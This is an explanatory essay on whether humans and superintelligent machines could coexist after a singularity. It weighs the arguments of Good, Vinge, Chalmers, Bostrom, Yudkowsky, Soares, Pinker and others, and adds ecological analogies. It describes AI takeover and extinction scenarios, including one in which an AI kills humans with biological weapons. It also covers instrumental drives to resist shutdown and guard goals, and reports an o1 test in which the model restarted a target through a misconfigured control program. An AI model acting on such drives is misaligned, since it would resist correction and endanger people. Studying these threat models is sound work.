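# Whether humans and machines could coexist after a technological singularity

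## What the singularity concept says and what coexistence would mean

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which machine intelligence improves itself beyond human understanding or control. The word came to technology through the mathematician John von Neumann. According to a colleague's 1958 paraphrase, he foresaw an "essential singularity" in history beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016) explains the modern use by analogy with a black hole. Just as nobody outside a black hole can see past its event horizon, nobody before a singularity can foresee what comes after it. Most accounts expect superintelligence to follow, meaning a system that greatly outperforms humans in almost every cognitive task.

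Many people infer that humans and machines would then be rival species and that only one of them could last. This idea is older than the computer. The English novelist Samuel Butler was writing about machines as humanity's successors in 1863. Whether the inference holds depends largely on what "singularity" and "coexistence" mean, and the writers who founded the subject used "singularity" to mean different things.

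### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

In 1965, I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked on German codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War, described the mechanism. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can. The better machine could do the same again, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

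Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, quotes Good's passage with its condition, while Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, leaves the condition out. The documentary filmmaker James Barrat, who prints the clause in italics in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, complains that writers almost always omit it. The omission matters because the clause is where Good turns from what the machine can do to how people would live with it. He imagines a machine far above humans in intellect but still in their service, and he opened his paper by claiming that human survival depended on building one early. This is an odd sort of control, because people would depend on the machine to tell them how to keep it in check, and a machine that needs to be kept in check should not be trusted to give those instructions.

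Good later lost faith in this picture. In 1998 he wrote a short biography to accompany an award, which nobody read aloud at the ceremony and which Barrat later got from Good's assistant. In it Good says he now suspects that "extinction" should replace "survival", because international competition will keep people from preventing a machine takeover. Nothing in the note suggests that he had changed his mind about what an ultraintelligent machine would want.

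Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, emphasized the limit on prediction, describing the singularity as a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He drew an analogy with evolution. Natural selection tests a design by letting animals live or die with it, while humans can run the test in their heads, thousands of times faster. He reasoned that minds able to run such tests much faster still would make the future as different from the human past as humans are from other animals. Vinge listed several possible routes to the singularity: computers that "wake up", large networks that do the same, intimate links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

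Vinge also wrote that "the human era will be ended", but he calls physical extinction only "one possibility", and not necessarily the scariest. A world that keeps human-level minds as parts of larger ones, some of them doing only signal processing, might be worse. In his more hopeful outcomes, humans become their own successors, and people who prefer to stay as they are receive benign treatment, perhaps even the appearance of being in charge. This range fits his definition of the singularity, because if every model fails past that point, he can't confidently predict who will survive it. Vinge admits that he has only analogies for what would happen a month or two after the event.

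The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil popularised the term with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. In his version, as Eden summarises it, superintelligence arrives in the form of posthumans, people whose biology has merged with technology and who leave disease, ageing and hunger behind. If everybody merged, there would be no separate group of humans left to coexist with machines, but if only some people did, the question would be whether they could live alongside those who had not.

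Eden, who studied accounts of the singularity for a London think tank, found that all the careful ones share three features: something accelerates, history breaks with the past, and superintelligence appears. They differ on who becomes superintelligent. In a singularity of artificial intelligence, software minds overtake people, while in a singularity of amplified intelligence, people themselves become the superior minds. Eden blames much of the confusion in public debate on mixing the two, because the first is usually presented as a danger and the second as a salvation.

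The distinction is useful, but the hopes and fears attached to it are less reliable. Vinge drew the same distinction in 1993 and hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be the safer option, but he ended up unsure. One of his informal reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that millions of years of evolution have left humans inclined to see competition as deadly, so a mind built from scratch might well be more benign than an amplified human one.

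### How far self-improvement had gone by late 2026

Good's argument requires each gain in machine intelligence to make the next one bigger or bring it sooner, and this has to continue. Machines that only help to build machines are not enough. By late 2026, AI laboratories were reporting a great deal of such help. OpenAI published a report on 18 November, and according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), its agents' estimated success rate on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI warned that part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks its researchers give the agents. The researchers who run the first, largest stage of training credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI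 released in September. For its November successor, some of them described working out ideas in conversation with the company's coding assistant. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that its engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Both companies are reporting on themselves, and lines of code are a poor measure of discovery.

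Does the help add up to a loop that feeds itself? Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out a threshold in September. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that would continue with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers and training chips. It occurs if three responses, each in proportional terms, multiply to more than one:

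(return to research effort) × (extra research effort from more capable AI) × (extra capability from better algorithms) > 1

The economists put the first term at about 1, since algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, and the third at about 6.5. The middle term must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, so one more point on the index must make AI research at least 15% more productive. They had only a rough proxy for the actual figure. Anthropic staff reported that Claude had made them four times as productive, over a period when Claude models gained 16 points. That implies a gain of about 9% per point (ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.09), which is below the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold claim is very likely too high. But they expect the gain per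 point to be rising, and they do not rule out its passing the threshold soon.

Good had written that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but he took for granted that machines would get better at finding ideas at least as fast as ideas got harder to find. The calculation shows that otherwise the process fizzles out, however clever the first machine is.

Newer evidence suggests a higher figure. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining confidential research, interviews and data on unreleased models. Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare* reports that the abilities of Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR attributes perhaps 80% of the speed-up to AI, an estimate it calls uncertain, and is confident that faster scaling of training compute did not cause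 it. It also judges that AI cannot yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the essential stages of training. These findings do not refute the September calculation, because the threshold concerns what would happen if a laboratory stopped hiring people and buying chips, and a laboratory can speed up while still doing both. But the 9% figure is an average over a period that began in February 2025, so it may well understate the figure for the end of 2026.

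Published experiments have had more modest results. Wen's survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), found systems that keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next change, but no proof of "unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement". The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a preprint of 16 November in which a mid-sized open model edited its own weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. In its best session, the model raised its score on unseen mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Each session restarted from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate from one session to the next, as an intelligence explosion would require.

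### Four places for humans

Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, asks what place people would have in a world with superintelligent machines if the loop does close. He defines superintelligence as being at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He sees four options: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. In isolation, humans carry on with little or no contact with the machines, perhaps because one side or the other lives in a virtual world. In inferiority, humans and machines share a world, but humans rank below the machines. In integration, humans become superintelligent themselves by enhancing their brains or moving their minds onto computers.

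Chalmers prefers integration. He sees isolation as a technological seclusion that would keep people from seeing progress elsewhere. He thinks inferiority may not work, because the machines would run so much faster than people, and that it could rob human lives of significance. But he acknowledges that with integration, people would probably have to give up their biological core entirely to keep pace in the long run.

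His list is about which future to want. Put to a different use, it shows how many things the word "coexist" can cover.

| Outcome | Do both populations persist? | Who shapes the human future? |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | No | No human |
| Isolation | Yes, apart | Humans, for as long as the machines leave them alone |
| Inferiority | Yes, together | Anything from humans to machines, depending on the terms |
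| Integration | Only if some people stay unaltered | Mostly the people who merged |

In the plainest sense, coexistence means both populations persist for a long time. Isolation and inferiority both fit this definition. Integration fits only if it is partial, and then the relationship between enhanced and unenhanced people closely resembles one of the other rows. A thoroughgoing believer in merger will find this pedantic, since on that view the people who merged still exist. Chalmers treats whether they do as an open problem, asking whether an uploaded mind would be conscious and whether it would be the same person.

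The inferiority row is the awkward one because it combines two questions, whether machines surpass humans in intellect and whether humans lose power. Good's docile machine is smarter than everyone but takes orders. Chalmers mentions machines that value human happiness above all else, and under them humans might live long, pleasant lives without deciding anything important. In Vinge's kindest scenario, it is hard to tell whether humans still hold power, since those who remain unaltered may only appear to be in control.

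The bad version of coexistence is usually called disempowerment, in which humans survive but permanently lose the ability to shape their future. This counts as coexistence on the plain definition, as would a few thousand people living on a reserve. Anyone who says that humans and machines can coexist therefore also needs to say how many humans would survive and on what terms. Similarly, an argument that humans would lose control does not establish that they would die out. People often confuse the two outcomes, partly because losing control would make extinction much harder to prevent.

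### The incompatibility claim

The belief that only one side can last often assumes that the contest is zero-sum, meaning every gain to one party is an equal loss to the other. In a positive-sum relation, the total can grow.

- Zero-sum: ten loaves lie on a table, and every loaf that one party takes is a loaf the other goes without.
- Positive-sum: two parties who bake five loaves each when alone bake sixteen together, and both can go home with eight.

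Machines and people could compete for a fixed supply, cooperate to produce more, or do both at once over different things. Chalmers worries that they might compete for space and energy, which seem fixed, like the loaves already on the table. Joint scientific work seems more like baking together, because it can increase the total. But a larger total doesn't guarantee each party a decent share. If one party took fifteen of the sixteen loaves, the other would get only one, which is worse than baking alone. The losing party would want to leave, and whether it could would depend on how much power it had.

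The incompatibility claim is that a singularity rules out lasting coexistence of humans and machines. Few people assert it in quite that form. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, come closest today with their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but they limit their claim to superintelligence built with methods like the present ones. Barrat believes that the intelligence explosion will not end well, and the subtitle of his book refers to the end of the human era. Chalmers argues that if a superintelligent system cared about scientific progress and was neutral about human existence, one could not expect humans to survive in the long run.

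Eden found that serious writers on the singularity almost uniformly dismiss the robot uprising of the films and see the danger in machines' indifference to people. That makes the worry more plausible, but also shows how much it depends on what the machines want, what they need, and how much people can still refuse them. A forecast that humanity will probably get those things wrong is a claim about engineering and politics. The claim that a singularity rules out coexistence is stronger, because it is about what the concept permits at all. A single coherent account of a singularity with humans still living after it would refute that claim. Candidates include Good's obedient machine and Vinge's people who stay as they are and are treated well.

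## Whether the concept rules out coexistence: the argument premise by premise

In a television interview in December 2014, the physicist Stephen Hawking warned that artificial intelligence would "take off on its own" and redesign itself ever faster. Humans, he said, "couldn't compete, and would be superseded". The computer scientist J. Mark Bishop, in *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, quotes the warning in order to reject it. Hawking went from the superiority of machines to the end of humans in a single step, and that step hides several others. Written out in full, the incompatibility claim needs five premises:

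1. Machines come to far exceed humans in ability.
2. This gives them decisive power, so people cannot stop them from doing what they choose.
3. Their goals lead them to use things that people need, such as land, energy and the matter of the Earth.
4. Sparing people costs more than the machines care to pay.
5. Nothing binds the machines beforehand to spare people anyway, neither an agreement nor a limit in their design.

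The five premises together imply that humans do not last. If any one of them fails, that conclusion no longer follows, though people might still end up poor, powerless or few.

### What follows from the definition

The first premise, that machines will far exceed humans, follows from the definition of an AI singularity, in which machines outgrow human understanding. A critic who rejects the premise therefore has to deny that such a singularity will happen, as Bishop does. He argues that computers lack consciousness, understanding and mathematical insight, so a human mind working with an AI will always be more powerful than the AI alone.

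Consciousness and understanding may not matter much here, since a chess program can beat a grandmaster without either. Mathematical insight is relevant to ability, but the argument from it now looks weaker. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, mentions that an internal OpenAI model recently solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. If that proof is correct, it is hard to say what insight the machine lacked. Even if Bishop were right, he would have shown only that there will be no singularity, while the incompatibility claim is about what happens if there is one.

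How much of the second premise follows from the concept of a singularity depends on the definition. Most of it follows if a singularity is defined as machines outgrowing human control. None of it follows from Good's version, in which the ultraintelligent machine takes orders. Intelligence alone would not give a machine power over people, because it would also need robots and factories, or people who do as it says.

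Machines might gain control peacefully. OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay that gives its author's views and not the company's, imagines a firm whose AI systems do the research, negotiate the contracts and run the manufacturing better than people can. If human managers only slow the firm down, they have a strong reason to give up control. If the same thing happened across the world economy, people would lose their leading role without anybody attacking them.

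Taking power by force looks harder. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, studied three ways in which AI might cause human extinction: nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate. They could not rule extinction out, but concluded that an actor who wanted it would have to overcome significant constraints. One of the researchers, Michael Vermeer, says in the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) that every forecast of extinction involves "critical untestable assumptions". That is a fair criticism of the forecasts, but it weakens the second premise less, because machines could have decisive power without the means to kill everyone, as long as they were able to ignore objections.

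Whether they get that far also depends on what people do first. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, puts the chance of losing control in the next few decades at "way above 50%" if people allow a "completely unfettered race" to build billions of superintelligent robots, according to CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*.

Vinge's version of the singularity is a point past which our models fail. This raises a different problem for the incompatibility claim, because the models that predict extinction would fail too. Someone who takes Vinge strictly can't call extinction nearly certain or promise coexistence.

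A defender of the extinction forecast could answer that people can often predict an outcome without predicting the steps. Nobody can foresee the moves of Stockfish, a chess program much stronger than any human, yet everyone knows that it will win. This is a good answer, but we are confident of the outcome because we know that Stockfish is designed to win. If it were designed to lose, or to arrange its pawns in a pattern, its strength would support a different forecast. Likewise, a superintelligence's strength is a reason to expect that it will achieve its goals, but doesn't show what those goals are. Someone who claims to know them is relying on at least one model that still works beyond the singularity, and so has given up Vinge's version of the concept.

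### Whether the machines would want what people need

In a 2012 paper, *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. He called this the orthogonality thesis. A "goal" here is whatever outcome a system's behaviour reliably steers towards, whether or not the system feels anything about it.

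Some philosophers who believe in objective moral truths reject Bostrom's thesis. They say a mind able to master all of mathematics would also discover that killing people is wrong. But this would protect people only if the machine acted on the discovery, and plenty of people know what morality requires and do something else. The thesis is about which minds are possible, and in Bostrom's view a superintelligence devoted to human welfare is as possible as one devoted to paperclips. It therefore contradicts the claim that a clever machine must be kind, without supporting the claim that it must be hostile.

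The support comes from a second idea, which the computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) and Bostrom developed further. Some things are useful for almost any final aim, so very different machines would seek the same instrumental goals. Take a machine whose only goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as it can:

- It calculates nothing once somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that.
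- It would calculate fewer digits if somebody gave it a different goal, so it has a reason to protect the goal it has.
- It would calculate faster with better algorithms, so it has a reason to improve itself.
- It would calculate more with more processors, and these need metal, land and electricity, which people also use.

The journalist Drew Clark, in *Instrumental Convergence and Machine Morality, in Washington and Silicon Valley*, gives much the same list and stresses that none of these drives requires consciousness or a desire to dominate. Omohundro presented them as tendencies that appear unless designers counteract them. They can also work in people's favour, because a machine that began with the goal of protecting people would have the same reason to guard that goal through every later upgrade.

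The argument therefore applies mainly to open-ended goals, like the pi machine's, where more is always better. A machine whose goal is to compute one million digits and then stop has little use for a second power station. Bostrom has pointed out that such a machine might keep checking its work because it could never be certain it had finished. Designers might prevent this by specifying how much certainty is enough. The argument also doesn't show that a machine whose goals include human welfare would threaten human life, since taking what people need would set back one of its own aims. Such a machine might still take people's decisions away from them.

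In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Eliezer Yudkowsky writes that he thinks bounded goals offer little safety. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would count it as a failure and build another. Companies want systems that solve hard problems, and he argues that training a system to do this also trains it to be tenacious. His example is a security test in which OpenAI's o1 model had to break into another computer to get a hidden string of text. When a bug kept the target computer from starting, the model found a misconfigured control program on the network, used it to start a fresh copy of the target, and had that copy print the text.

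In this example, o1 pursued a narrow task persistently. But it did not go on to collect processors once it had the text, so it behaved as a machine with a bounded goal would. The example shows less about what a system would do with the rest of the world, which is the question here.

Yudkowsky also gives two technical reasons why a machine might not leave energy for humans. A machine that prefers to exert little effort might build a successor without that preference, because doing so could take the least effort. And if training gives a machine a hundred wants, probably at least one has no upper limit, which is enough to make the machine want all the energy. But if those wants happened to include a small attachment to humans, that might be enough for the machine to leave them something. Yudkowsky would reply, reasonably, that there are far more ways for a want to be unlimited than for it to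 be about human welfare.

One machine with unlimited goals might also be enough to endanger many machines with modest ones. In *"Superintelligence.com" Founder's Plan To Get P(Doom) Below 0.01%*, Liron Shapira and Craig Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who hopes that networks of AIs will check one another, disagree about whether peaceful "stoner" AIs could survive next to a "Caesar" AI whose goal is to conquer the universe. If they couldn't, a world full of machines with modest goals would be safe only as long as nobody built one with unlimited goals.

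### Whether sparing people would cost too much

Even machines with unlimited wants might leave people alone if they had to give up almost nothing to do so. A popular argument for optimism is that superintelligent machines would not need the Earth because the solar system is so large.

One can work out the price of the sunlight. The Sun's light spreads over a sphere whose radius is the distance from the Sun to the Earth, d, about 150 billion metres. The Earth, with radius R of about 6.4 million metres, blocks a disc of that light:

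πR² / 4πd² = R² / 4d² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

The Earth catches about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output, so machines that had surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose only that much by leaving a gap for us. At 100 watts each, eight billion human bodies use 800 gigawatts, about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, although growing food would take much more.

Yudkowsky did this calculation himself (with help from an AI model) and says it is not reassuring. Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, has about $170 billion, and the same fraction of his fortune is $77.18. He will not send you that amount just because he can afford to. People also could not count on buying the sunlight, since comparative advantage does not guarantee that their work would be worth the resources needed to keep them alive.

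Suppose that sparing people takes a share *c* of a machine's resources, and that *k* is the largest share it would give up for their sake. It spares them if *k* is greater than *c*. Yudkowsky argues that if *k* is zero, it makes no difference how small *c* is. He also accepts that his conclusion would not hold for a machine with "some fondness" for something that lives on Earth and needs sunlight. In the comments on the LessWrong version of his essay, *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, one reader quotes his sentence about superintelligences that "don't care about you" and agrees that it holds if they don't care. Whether they would care at all remains in dispute.

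The dispute is also about *c*, because sunlight is probably not the main thing machines would give up by leaving humans alone. The calculation applies to a time when machines already have collectors all round the Sun, but they would start out on Earth, where the mines, factories and power stations are. "AI 2027", a scenario Alexander wrote with several forecasters in 2025, has an ending in which an AI builds factories and solar panels around the humans for about three months, then decides they are too much of an impediment and kills them with biological weapons. Humans left free could also build a rival superintelligence, since they would already have built one.

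The amount machines would have to give up for our sake might rise again much later. *On eating the sun*, another forum essay, treats the Sun as a store of matter and energy for making computers, since it holds the vast majority of the mass within four light years. If machines meant to take it apart, keeping it shining on us as it does now would require them to give up much more than 4.5 parts in ten billion. They could light the Earth artificially instead, but again only if they cared to.

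Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, argued in a 2023 exchange with Nate Soares that *k* might well be a little above zero. People's messy values include some slight concern for the preferences of weaker creatures, and machines that learned from human writing might pick up something similar. Perhaps a trillionth of everything a machine cares about could be enough, because its resources would be so great. If machines controlled a thousand stars like the Sun, the sunlight that reaches Earth would be less than a trillionth of their energy. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has argued along the same lines and treats takeover and extinction as separate questions. Neither finds this very comforting, since a great many people could die while the machines were taking control.

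Soares answered that the kind of concern matters as much as the amount. To save us, a machine would have to care about letting existing people live as they want to, which is a very specific concern. He doubted that even humans care about weaker creatures in this way. He might pay five dollars to satisfy the preferences of all fish, he wrote, but not if the same five dollars could turn the fish into creatures that understood friendship. A machine with a slight fondness for people might likewise prefer improved people, or small ones that ran on less power.

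This is a strong answer to the claim that slight concern would be enough, but it is weaker as an argument for extinction. Humans sometimes pay to leave other species as they are, for example in nature reserves, partly because they value the wild animal more than an improved one. Nobody has shown how often training would produce such an attachment. Christiano's argument depends on it being fairly common, while Soares's depends on it being very rare. Neither the size of the Sun nor the definition of a singularity can settle which is right.

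### The case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training can't reliably give an AI the drives its engineers intended. Engineers run a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the system's outputs score well, rather than writing goals into the system directly. Many different sets of drives would lead to the same good scores, so training can't reliably select the intended ones.

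The book compares this with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who reproduced, but it left their descendants with a taste for sugar and sex, not a wish to have as many children as possible. The difference hardly showed until technology gave people more options and they invented contraception and calorie-free sweeteners. A superintelligence would have far more options than it had in training, so the gap between what its makers rewarded and what it wanted could grow much wider. Keeping humans alive and free would almost never be the best way to get whatever strange things it wanted. It would not need people as workers or trading partners and would have no particular reason to keep them as pets.

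The book's last step is that engineers normally learn from failures, such as a bridge collapse, but may not get a second try with a machine able to take over the world. Techniques that worked on weaker systems would have to work the first time on a stronger one, under conditions that nobody had been able to test.

In this form, the argument does not require machines to be malicious, to pursue a single goal obsessively, or to have inner experiences. Asked whether Stockfish really "wants" to win, Yudkowsky and Soares reply, "That's between you and your dictionary." The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* objects that the question matters for prediction, and that much of their book makes sense only if machines become conscious. The objection seems wrong for chess, because Stockfish wins whether or not it really wants to. But a chess engine's programmers know what counts as winning. Nobody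 has written that down for a superintelligence, so Yudkowsky and Soares have to infer what it would pursue from how its makers trained it.

The evolutionary comparison makes it plausible that a machine would want something other than what its makers intended, but it is less clear that the machine would have no regard for people. Human motives diverged from what natural selection favoured, and one result is that people care for other animals, including stray dogs. The comparison also rests on a single case, and companies can test and retrain their systems in ways that evolution could not. Defenders of the argument would reply that testing only helps until a system is clever enough to recognise a test.

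Even if the argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's book is correct, it does not show that humans and superintelligent machines could never coexist, because it covers only AI built with something like present methods. Mindplex's *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine*, a hostile review, quotes a footnote in which Yudkowsky and Soares accept that life from Earth, including superhuman minds, should eventually "fill the stars with fun and wonder", and ask only that people not rush. They evidently think that a good future with superintelligence is possible, but that nobody knows how to build one yet.

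### Pinker and Alexander

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker has argued for years that fears of a machine takeover confuse intelligence with ambition. In a passage that appears in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, he calls this "the fallacy that intelligence implies a will to power" and says the two traits just happen to go together in *Homo sapiens*. He adds that a system which pursued paperclips and ignored every other goal would be "artificially stupid", and that no advanced society would build it and put it in charge.

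The first part is right, but it doesn't answer Omohundro or Bostrom. Anyone who says that intelligence brings no particular motive with it accepts much of the orthogonality thesis, and must also accept that intelligence brings no built-in wish to be kind. Readers made a similar complaint in the comments on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, where Pinker mocked the idea that an intelligent tool would develop "an alpha-male lust for domination". They replied that he seemed not to know the argument from instrumental goals. The pi machine would need electricity to reach its goal even if it had no desire to dominate.

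If societies refuse to give power to systems they do not trust, the second premise may never come true. That depends on companies and governments being careful, and Pinker has become less sure that they are. According to an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, he now admits he underestimated how capable language models would become and did not foresee how recklessly companies would release them.

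In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), Pinker declined Alexander's challenge to a public debate but stood by his view that most doom scenarios are "preposterous". One of his arguments is that doomers treat intelligence as a single quantity that can keep rising until it amounts to omniscience. Any real intelligent system, he says, is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

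Alexander replied with his own open letter, which says that his case requires only the obvious fact that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, and that the process behind this improvement will continue. He cites a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in AI systems' benchmark scores. He also cites a joke paper from 2017, which "proved" that machines could never be larger than humans because size has several dimensions. Although a snake is longer than a person but not as tall, a cruise ship is still bigger than a person.

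This argument is convincing about the first premise. A machine that is better than people at some tasks and worse at others could still eventually overtake them at all of them. But the argument does not refute Pinker's point about experiments. A machine that had to build equipment and wait for results would gain power more slowly than one that could work everything out by thinking, so people would have more time to notice and respond. We also cannot infer from how steeply ability rises what goals the machines will have or what they would give up to spare us.

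Pinker answered at length on 23 November with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), which opens with the biological weapons in "AI 2027". He notes that Alexander has put the probability of human extinction from AI at between one in five and one in three. Pinker thinks this is much too high. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes his earlier complaint that the doomers' reasoning adds "one dubious assumption after another".

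If each of the five premises has an 80% chance of being true, given that the ones before it are, the chance that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about one in three. At 72% each, it is about one in five. So a person can find every premise quite likely and still expect humans to survive. But this calculation can understate a danger if people forget to assume the earlier premises when they judge the later ones. For example, an agreement that people can't enforce is much less likely to bind machines that already have decisive power.

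Alexander's range covers the whole future, including the possibility that superintelligence never arrives, so his figure for a world that has it should be somewhat higher. That figure would have to reach certainty to support the incompatibility claim, and he doesn't believe it does. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) quotes a passage of his letter in which he wants scientists to have the time and resources to solve the alignment problem, so that humanity can "enter the future with confidence". He describes a permanent ban on smarter-than-human AI as "permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". He couldn't consistently hold these views if he believed that humans and superintelligent machines can never live together.

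## Ecological competition and past encounters between unequal species

Many people conclude from biology that humans and machines could not coexist. They reason that when a more capable species arrives, the less capable one dies out, and that machines would be the more capable species. This argument holds only if machines resemble a species closely enough for ecology to apply to them, and if less capable species have tended to die out in such encounters.

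### Whether AI systems form a species

Textbooks usually define a species as a group of organisms that can interbreed and produce fertile offspring. AI systems don't meet this definition, but neither do bacteria, which still evolve and compete.

Haseltine (2026), a former professor at Harvard Medical School, sets a lower bar in *A New Form Of Life*. He counts anything as alive if it reproduces, varies, undergoes selection and takes energy from its surroundings, and he thinks AI systems do all of this. He answers the objection that they depend on data centres by saying that a virus does nothing until it gets into a cell, and that people would die without the Earth's atmosphere. This is a fair reply about dependence, but it doesn't address who does the copying. A virus's genome directs the cell to make more viruses, whereas a language model's weights contain no such instruction. Normally an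 engineer copies them because somebody is paying to use the model.

It is also unclear what would count as one AI. A company may run the same weights as a hundred thousand simultaneous copies, each handling a different conversation, and these could be counted as one individual or as a hundred thousand. The running hardware is probably the sensible unit for questions about land and electricity, since it takes up space and uses power. The weights or the design are the sensible unit for questions about evolution, because later systems inherit them.

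Inheritance is easier to find among AI systems. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) uses three conditions for natural selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. None of these requires parents and offspring. A new model can resemble an older one because engineers adjusted the older one's weights, trained the new one on the older one's output, or reused a design and a dataset that worked. Companies also imitate their rivals, so traits can spread between lineages (families of systems whose later versions inherit traits from earlier ones), much as genes pass between bacteria.

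AI systems therefore form evolving populations, though hardly a species. This may be enough for competition. Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, borrows heavily from ecology but denies that AI is literally another species. Two populations compete whenever both need the same limited resources, and neither has to be alive. Horses, for example, lost most of their work to engines, which are not a species.

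### Gorillas, Neanderthals and dogs

The best-known case is the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of gorillas. The human and gorilla lineages split roughly ten million years ago, humans became more intelligent, and the future of gorillas now depends on what people allow. Russell's "gorilla problem" is whether humans could keep control of their own future alongside machines more intelligent than they are.

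Humans outnumber gorillas by more than 20,000 to one, and gorillas have had no control over whether their populations shrank or recovered. Western lowland gorillas, by far the most numerous kind, numbered about 360,000 in 2013 and were declining by about 2.7% a year, a rate that halves a population in about 25 years. In the Virunga mountains of central Africa, the number of mountain gorillas fell to about 250 in 1981 but recovered to about 600 by 2016 under the protection of rangers and vets.

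Neanderthals were much closer to us in ability, and they disappeared about 40,000 years ago, within several thousand years of modern humans spreading through Europe. Seneca Effect's blog essay *The Limits to AIs* argues that our ancestors displaced the Neanderthals by occupying an overlapping niche, not by exterminating them. Other explanations include the unstable climate and the small size of Neanderthal groups, which might have died out through inbreeding and bad luck.

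Modern humans and Neanderthals also interbred. People with ancestry outside Africa get roughly 2% of their DNA from Neanderthals. Across more than six billion people, that is equivalent to about a hundred million Neanderthal genomes, far more than existed when Neanderthals were alive, though most of it consists of the same fragments repeated in many people. Whether Neanderthals survived depends on whether survival means that their genes persist or that they continue as a distinct population. A merger of humans with machines would raise the same difficulty.

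Dogs descend from wolves that began living with people at least 15,000 years ago. The world now has at least 700 million dogs and perhaps 200,000 to 250,000 wolves, or about 3,000 dogs for each wolf. By population, the animals that attached themselves to a more intelligent species did far better than their independent relatives. But people decide which pets may breed, and they put down many unwanted dogs.

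In *What is Intelligence?*, the Google researcher Agüera y Arcas (2025) sees symbiosis as a better guide to AI than a ranking of species by dominance. His example is mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy and descend from free-living bacteria that moved into another cell well over a billion years ago. Mitochondria are now in nearly every animal cell and can no longer live on their own.

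A writer can therefore get almost any answer by choosing the case. The gorilla case suggests that the weaker species survives without power, the Neanderthal case that it disappears but is partly absorbed, and the dog case that it becomes numerous under another species' control. The answer depends just as much on which species represents humans. Russell puts people in the gorillas' place, but when the philosopher Maarten Boudry compares AI systems to dogs, people are the breeders. A pessimist could use the same case with people as the dogs.

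The famous examples are also a biased sample. Gorillas can be cited as an example of coexistence only because they have survived so far. Seneca Effect lists five human species that were alive 50,000 years ago, and four of them are extinct. Unlike people with AI, none of these animals designed the species that overtook it or could influence what that species wanted.

### The competition equations

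It would help to know why some encounters end in extinction and others do not. Ecologists often begin with how far two populations need the same things. In the 1920s, Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra independently developed equations for interacting populations. With *H* for the number of humans and *M* for the number of machines, the version for competition is:

dH/dt = r·H·(1 − (H + a·M) / K_H)

dM/dt = s·M·(1 − (M + b·H) / K_M)

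Here *r* and *s* are the populations' growth rates when each has plenty of room. K_H and K_M are the carrying capacities, the number of each that the environment could support without the other. The overlap *a* is the share of one human's resources that each machine uses, and *b* is the share of one machine's resources that each human uses.

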